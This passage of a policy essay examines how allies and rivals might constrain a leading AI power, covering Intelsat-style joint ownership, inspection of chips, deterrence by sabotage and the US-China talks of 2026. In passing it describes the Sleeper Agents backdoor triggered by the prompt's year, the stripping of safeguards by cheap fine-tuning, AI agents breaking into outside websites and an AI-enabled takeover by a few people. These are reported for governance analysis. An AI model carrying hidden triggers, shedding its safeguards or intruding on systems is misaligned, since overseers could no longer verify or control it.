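**Several suppliers** protect an ally only if they answer to different governments. The San Francisco Declaration calls for reducing "excessive dependencies" through trusted supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but for now those chains mostly supply American models. Chinese developers offer models that anyone can download and keep, but an ally would still depend on those developers for the next version and might not trust the models it had downloaded. With a second supplier, the leader can no longer cut off a dangerous user on its own, which is why the United States and Europe had to negotiate over the signal of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. A second supplier can also help the leader, just as an allied navigation system helps GPS users when GPS fails.

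**Mutual dependence** gives the ally something to withhold. Britain used its share of Congolese uranium to get some information in 1948, but the Americans needed that uranium less as they found other sources. The Netherlands has a stronger position in AI because American companies can't get the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. The Emirates could gain some leverage if American developers come to need the computing power in Abu Dhabi. The security risk is that the host could threaten to close the site or try to copy the models inside it. Allies that joined Pax Silica had minerals, factories and machines to offer, and could have asked for guaranteed access before they signed. An ally with nothing the leader needs would have to seek a share in running the system, as countries did with the satellite network Intelsat.

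## Joint ownership, inspection and the power to retaliate

A country that owns part of a system may get access, a vote and a share of the profits. Without a stake, it can ask to inspect the leader's work or rely on its ability to retaliate if the leader tries to dominate it. Governments have used all three approaches, hoping they would still work after the leader grew stronger.

### Why a leader might bind itself

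In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asked why states that had just won a major war sometimes gave weaker ones a say in running the peace. The weaker states feared that the winner would dominate or abandon them. If it instead set up institutions that limited its own power and gave them a voice, they would accept an order that favoured the winner, and the winner would spend less on making them obey. After 1945 the United States did this through institutions including NATO and the International Monetary Fund.

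A leader binds itself to shared institutions because it expects its advantage to shrink. Suppose its payoff under shared institutions would be 6 whatever happened. Without them, its payoff would be 9 if its lead lasted, but only 2 if others caught up, because they would owe it nothing. It should bind itself if it thinks its lead has less than about a 57 per cent chance of lasting. A first possessor that expected a decisive strategic advantage would put the chance much higher and would not bind itself. Others should therefore press for shared institutions while the leader is still unsure how far ahead it will get.

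The institutions also have to be hard to leave. Ikenberry thinks they become harder to leave as officials, companies and armies organise their work around them. Randall Schweller and other critics doubt that institutions restrain a strong state that badly wants something. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold without consulting those governments, although the post-war monetary system rested on the American promise to do so. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. NATO and the International Monetary Fund survived both decisions. These institutions probably made American conduct more predictable, but they did not stop the United States from acting alone when it cared enough.

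### Intelsat's voting shares

Intelsat began in August 1964, when eleven governments agreed to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Each member's vote matched its share of the investment. Comsat, a private company that represented the United States, started with 61 per cent and managed the network. Western European countries together had about 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the rest. When new countries joined, everyone's share shrank, but the rules kept Comsat above half.

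Comsat could block any decision, but to pass an important one it needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes, for a total of 73.5 per cent. Comsat and the other members outside Western Europe had only 69.5 per cent between them, so the Western Europeans could block an important decision if they voted together.

The Europeans had accepted these terms only for an interim period, and the agreement provided for talks on a permanent arrangement, which took effect in 1973. Members' shares now followed their use of the network, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes. By the early 1980s the American share was about a quarter. The United States had given up its majority in a system it had largely built, and had gained a single network that most countries used and helped pay for.

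The United States kept other kinds of power. Only it could launch large satellites for its allies, and it launched the two Franco-German Symphonie satellites, in 1974 and 1975, on condition that they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition persuaded Europeans that they needed their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, so joint ownership reassured America's allies but did not include its main adversary.

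In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a neglected alternative to the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, the usual models for an international AI project. They expect AGI to be used mainly for commerce, as satellites were. Intelsat also shows that a leader can start quickly with a few partners and settle the permanent terms later. This seems the most useful part of the comparison, because the leader has to make its concessions before it knows how much it is giving up.

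But a telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and Intelsat's members owned their own stations, so the United States could not reach French customers without France's cooperation. An AI data centre in Texas could run a factory or a cyberattack without help from the project's other owners. Those owners would have less to withhold if the Americans ignored their votes.

### Buying shares in the leader

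In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies build AGI and that people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. This would need no new organisation. The host government would regulate safety, strengthen corporate governance rules and reduce the risk that it or a successor would expropriate the owners. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than a treaty organisation if AGI is close.

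If a country's citizens and pension funds held 2 per cent of the company, they would get 2 per cent of any dividends. They would already own the shares when the profits came, so they would not have to prove future losses, a difficulty that weakens the Windfall Clause. A rival whose citizens owned a large stake would also have less reason to sabotage the company.

Richer countries can buy more shares, however, so the poorest would own the least. Founders often keep special shares with extra votes, which leaves outside shareholders with a claim on profits but little control over how the company uses its technology. The American government can also block foreign investments on security grounds, and would be most likely to block Chinese buyers. Dividends are also poor protection against domination, because a company that gained great political power could stop paying them.

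### Could the host state seize the project?

In 1956 the British government owned about 44 per cent of the Suez Canal Company, and French investors held much of the rest. That July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company and promised to compensate its shareholders. Britain and France invaded together with Israel, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and eventually paid the shareholders.

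The American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. These protections would help foreign owners get their money back, but they would not preserve the owners' say in how an AI system behaved. A government can also control a project without seizing it. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models within hours, without any change in the company's ownership.

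The owners could make seizure less useful by spreading data centres among several countries, as the planners of 1946 wanted to do with uranium plants. They could also encrypt the model's weights so that running it required keys from, say, three of four governments. A host with both the chips and the engineers might still get round the encryption or train a new model. In November 2026, however, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforced this, a single government could reach all those companies' future sites.

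### Owners who disagree about the future

Suppose two countries manage to own an AI system together that will act for both of them for years. They might agree that it should always give equal weight to each country's interests. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that if the owners have different beliefs, both would prefer another arrangement, at least when they sign the agreement.

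In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects a 90 per cent chance of 30, which is worth 27, so both choose the bet.

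The same thing happens when a system makes many decisions over time. An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one owner better off, in that owner's own judgment, without making another worse off. Critch and Russell prove that under such an agreement, the weight on each owner's interests must depend on how well that owner's beliefs predicted what the system has since observed. The system starts with agreed weights and multiplies each by the probability that the owner assigned to those observations.

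Suppose both countries start with equal weight, and each year something happens that the first thought 60 per cent likely and the second thought 40 per cent likely. The first country's weight grows by half relative to the second's every year. After ten years, the first country has about 98 per cent of the total.

Both countries signed because each expected to be the better predictor. By the tenth year the loser has almost no influence and a strong reason to break the agreement, so an arrangement meant to solve a commitment problem has created another. A country with better AI would probably also predict better, which would add to its lead. The owners could guarantee each country a minimum share of influence, for example 30 per cent. Both would expect to gain a little less at the start, but the loser would have more reason to stay. The result also assumes that each owner knows what the other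 believes, but governments often hide what they expect.

### What inspectors could check

Part-owners and rivals both need to know what the leader is doing. They can learn most about things that are large, expensive and hard to move. Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start from the factories' sales records and then count the chips in each data centre. A hundred thousand leading chips, including their cooling and networking, draw roughly 150 megawatts, and a site that size has power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

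An inspector who counted chips only at declared sites in China would miss those in data centres rented abroad and those smuggled in. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of the advanced computing power China would have by the end of 2027 would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

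A limit on chips gets weaker as algorithms improve. If a training run would take three months on all of China's computing power, it would take more than three and a half years on the smuggled 7 per cent. But if better methods halve the necessary computing every year, a team that waited two years could then finish the run in under eleven months on the same chips.

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was processing. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training run, and they would repeat short stretches of the run on their own machines to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a chip had spent a month on an undeclared run, its fingerprints would match nothing in the record. Inspectors would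 need to examine only a random sample of chips, because a large run uses thousands.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND paper by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistle-blowers. Independent methods help because a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. But some of these devices have yet to be built, or tested against a government determined to fool them.

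| Promise | What outsiders could check | How a holder could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of chips | Factory sales, visits, power use | Smuggle them or rent them abroad |
| Train nothing above a certain size | Records from chips, repeated in part | Use undeclared chips, or need fewer |
| Pause large training runs | Power use and network traffic, roughly | Present training as service to customers |
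| Stop improving algorithms | Staff interviews, whistle-blowers | Keep the work to a small team |
| Limit internal use of a model | Logs and inspectors on site | Alter the logs or run a hidden copy |
| Build models that refuse to help seize power | Tests and training records | Retrain a copy |

Work on algorithms is hard to detect because a few people can do much of it with notebooks and small experiments. Internal use is hard to detect because a model helping its developer with research runs on the same chips, in much the same way, as one serving customers. Training used to look different from serving customers because thousands of chips had to exchange data constantly. But developers now do much of it by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and generating those attempts looks like serving customers. The flaw at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of its agents'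 actions shows that a company may not fully know how its own models are being used.

A laggard probably worries less about a leader's public releases than about its internal use of models, such as using its best unreleased model to build a better one or to plan a cyberattack. The promises that are easiest to check therefore leave out much of what laggards worry about, but they are still worth having because a leader short of chips cannot do much with a secret algorithm for long.

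### AI systems that refuse to serve domination

A developer could also try to build the limit into the AI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A ruler who wants to dominate has always needed soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did that work, their refusal could replace some of the protection that human refusal provides.

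This would be a hard commitment device if it worked, but the holder can undo it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that they could strip most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Later models may be harder to change, but their developers hold the weights and have far more resources than the researchers did. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A foreign government would worry most about a specialised military model.

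Outsiders who wanted to confirm that a model would refuse would first test it with many requests, some disguised, but tests alone could miss a hidden exception. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Inspectors would therefore also need to see the training data, and to know that the model in use was the one they had tested. They could use a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights to check that two copies were identical, but this would not rule out a third copy.

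The outsiders are then back to checking which models the holder runs internally. People also disagree about what counts as domination. A Chinese official might regard American control of the sea lanes as domination, while an American might call it keeping the peace. A model that refused too readily would be useless to either government. Its owner would also want to be able to correct it if it refused for bad reasons, and an owner who can correct a model can also remove its refusals.

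### Choosing to stay vulnerable

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each agreed to remain almost undefended against the other's missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one builds a shield that can stop 95. The shield would do little against an attack by all 1,000. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the rival's warheads, the shield could stop all but five of the remaining 100. Such a shield may therefore be far more useful to the side that attacks first, and a rival would see it as preparation for a first strike.

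The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore the radar down. The United States could safely wait six years because one unfinished radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

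A party could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Russia objected but was by then too weak to make him reconsider. It still had enough missiles to overwhelm any shield the United States could build, so the immediate danger was small.

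The treaty lasted thirty years, and for most of that time the two sides were roughly equal. Each made a sacrifice in return for the same sacrifice by the other. A clear leader in AI would have to make itself vulnerable while it was ahead, and a treaty it could leave with six months' notice would bind it only until it felt safe leaving.

### Threatening to disable AI projects

A laggard may not wait for the leader to choose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence will have its project disabled by rivals before it succeeds. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies,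 and finally bomb data centres. Each state would hold back from making such a bid because it knows how its rivals would respond.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, since AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want governments to say which projects would provoke them and how they would respond, put data centres far from cities, and improve their spying so that they do not act on false alarms. In time, governments might agree on inspections. By November 2026 Wang was chief AI officer of Meta, whose data centres might be among the targets.

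The threat of sabotage is better timed than most of the arrangements above. Rivals would act before the shift in power, while they still could, as in a preventive attack. Sabotage need not end the leader's project permanently if rivals can repeat it, but it has to be quite reliable. Suppose a leader gets 5.5 if it holds back, 9 from a successful bid and 4.5 from one that its rivals sabotage. It will bid unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 78 per cent chance of working. If a failed bid would also start a war that left the leader with nothing, a 39 per cent chance would be enough to deter it, so the threat is more effective when it is more likely to cause a disaster.

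Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Here a state would attack first to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, and it would have to judge when the rival had come too close. Developers could also harden their data centres or spread the work among them. A government that doubted it could attack later might then attack early, and one that expected an attack might speed up its work.

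Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), examines how well rivals can track a developer's progress. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress if a developer can get similar results with less computing, as the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to. A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to notice in time. More spying could help, but the target might mistake it for preparation to attack.

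Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states have long deterred one another without exact red lines or perfect information. They say rivals should most fear a project in which AI systems do nearly all the research on their successors, and that such a project would need a great deal of computing power and be hard to hide from a capable spy agency. They also think the alternatives are worse, since rivals would not stay passive during an uncontested race.

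That last reply is strong against anyone who favours racing but weaker against RAND's point about timing. By September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February. If rivals think the danger begins when AI leads nearly all of a company's AI research, they have to decide whether to act at 50 or 80 per cent, knowing that the share can change a great deal in six months and that the figure comes from the company itself.

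The threat to retaliate also protects few people, since China or the United States could make it but Kenya could not. Even when it works, it only stops a leader from getting a decisive advantage and doesn't give anyone a share of the benefits.

### Public research and vulnerable computers

AI 2040's *Plan A* (2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, combines openness with a similar threat. They wrote it to recommend a course of action and to test that recommendation, but they do not expect governments to follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Developers make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and humanity puts off superintelligence until 2040. The powers deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy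 the others' computing power.

The two parts fit together quite well. Inspectors can hardly check secret algorithms, but these matter less if everyone has nearly the same ones. Computing power remains scarce, but it is physical and easier to count or destroy. Public research also answers part of Arnold's objection, since rivals could read about one another's progress and would have less need to guess. A developer that is level with dozens of others is no longer a first possessor and has no great lead to make promises about.

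AI 2040 gives a reason a leader might agree. Larsen and colleagues think that even if a company kept control of superintelligence, a handful of people, or one person, would have the world's only such systems for some months and could use them to take over. They do not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the danger. By agreeing, a government that believed both claims would give up an advantage it could not safely use.

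But published research could not be taken back. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, every country would still have four years of shared discoveries, and the race could resume with more competitors. The papers would also be open to terrorists, and a hidden project would get most of its research from them. The threat to destroy computing power would become harder to carry out as hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on the same data centres. Larsen and colleagues compare Plan A with four alternatives and ask critics to judge it against other actual plans. That is fair, since *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves the leader's secrecy largely in place, so rivals would still have to guess what the leader was doing.

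### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to anything as ambitious. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without them. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

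After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use this term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Since the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology, they could easily disagree about what counts as an incident.

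Neither text defined one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The question is practical because OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if agents got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, Beijing would need some assurance that it was not under attack. That need would be greater if each country expected the other to sabotage its AI projects.

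On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

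The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a more specific principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted. The Czech outlet also asked whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

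| Commitment | Written record | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI | Texts from both governments | Whether the meetings take place |
| Run a channel for AI incidents | Texts from both governments | Whether someone answers, but not what the caller leaves out |
| Exchange testing methods | Bessent's prepared remarks | What it receives, but not what the sender keeps back |
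| Keep AI under human control | The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting | Very little without a definition |
| Involve humans in military decisions | None from the talks | Almost nothing |
| Set up joint guardrails | None from the talks | Nothing yet |

The military promise is particularly hard to verify. A satellite could find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it could not show whether an officer had studied a target for an hour or approved it as soon as a machine recommended it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise may still help if both armies want to keep people in charge anyway, since each could then resist pressure at home to automate to keep up with the other.

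For now each side relies more on its ability to hurt the other's economy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. It could have retaliated simply by letting the pause expire. The threat of export curbs is milder than sabotage, and China can withdraw or repeat it, but it has more to do with trade than with how either country would use superintelligence.

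Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were running things, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and his term ends in January 2029. By early December the two presidents were preparing to meet again at the mid-December G20 summit in Miami.
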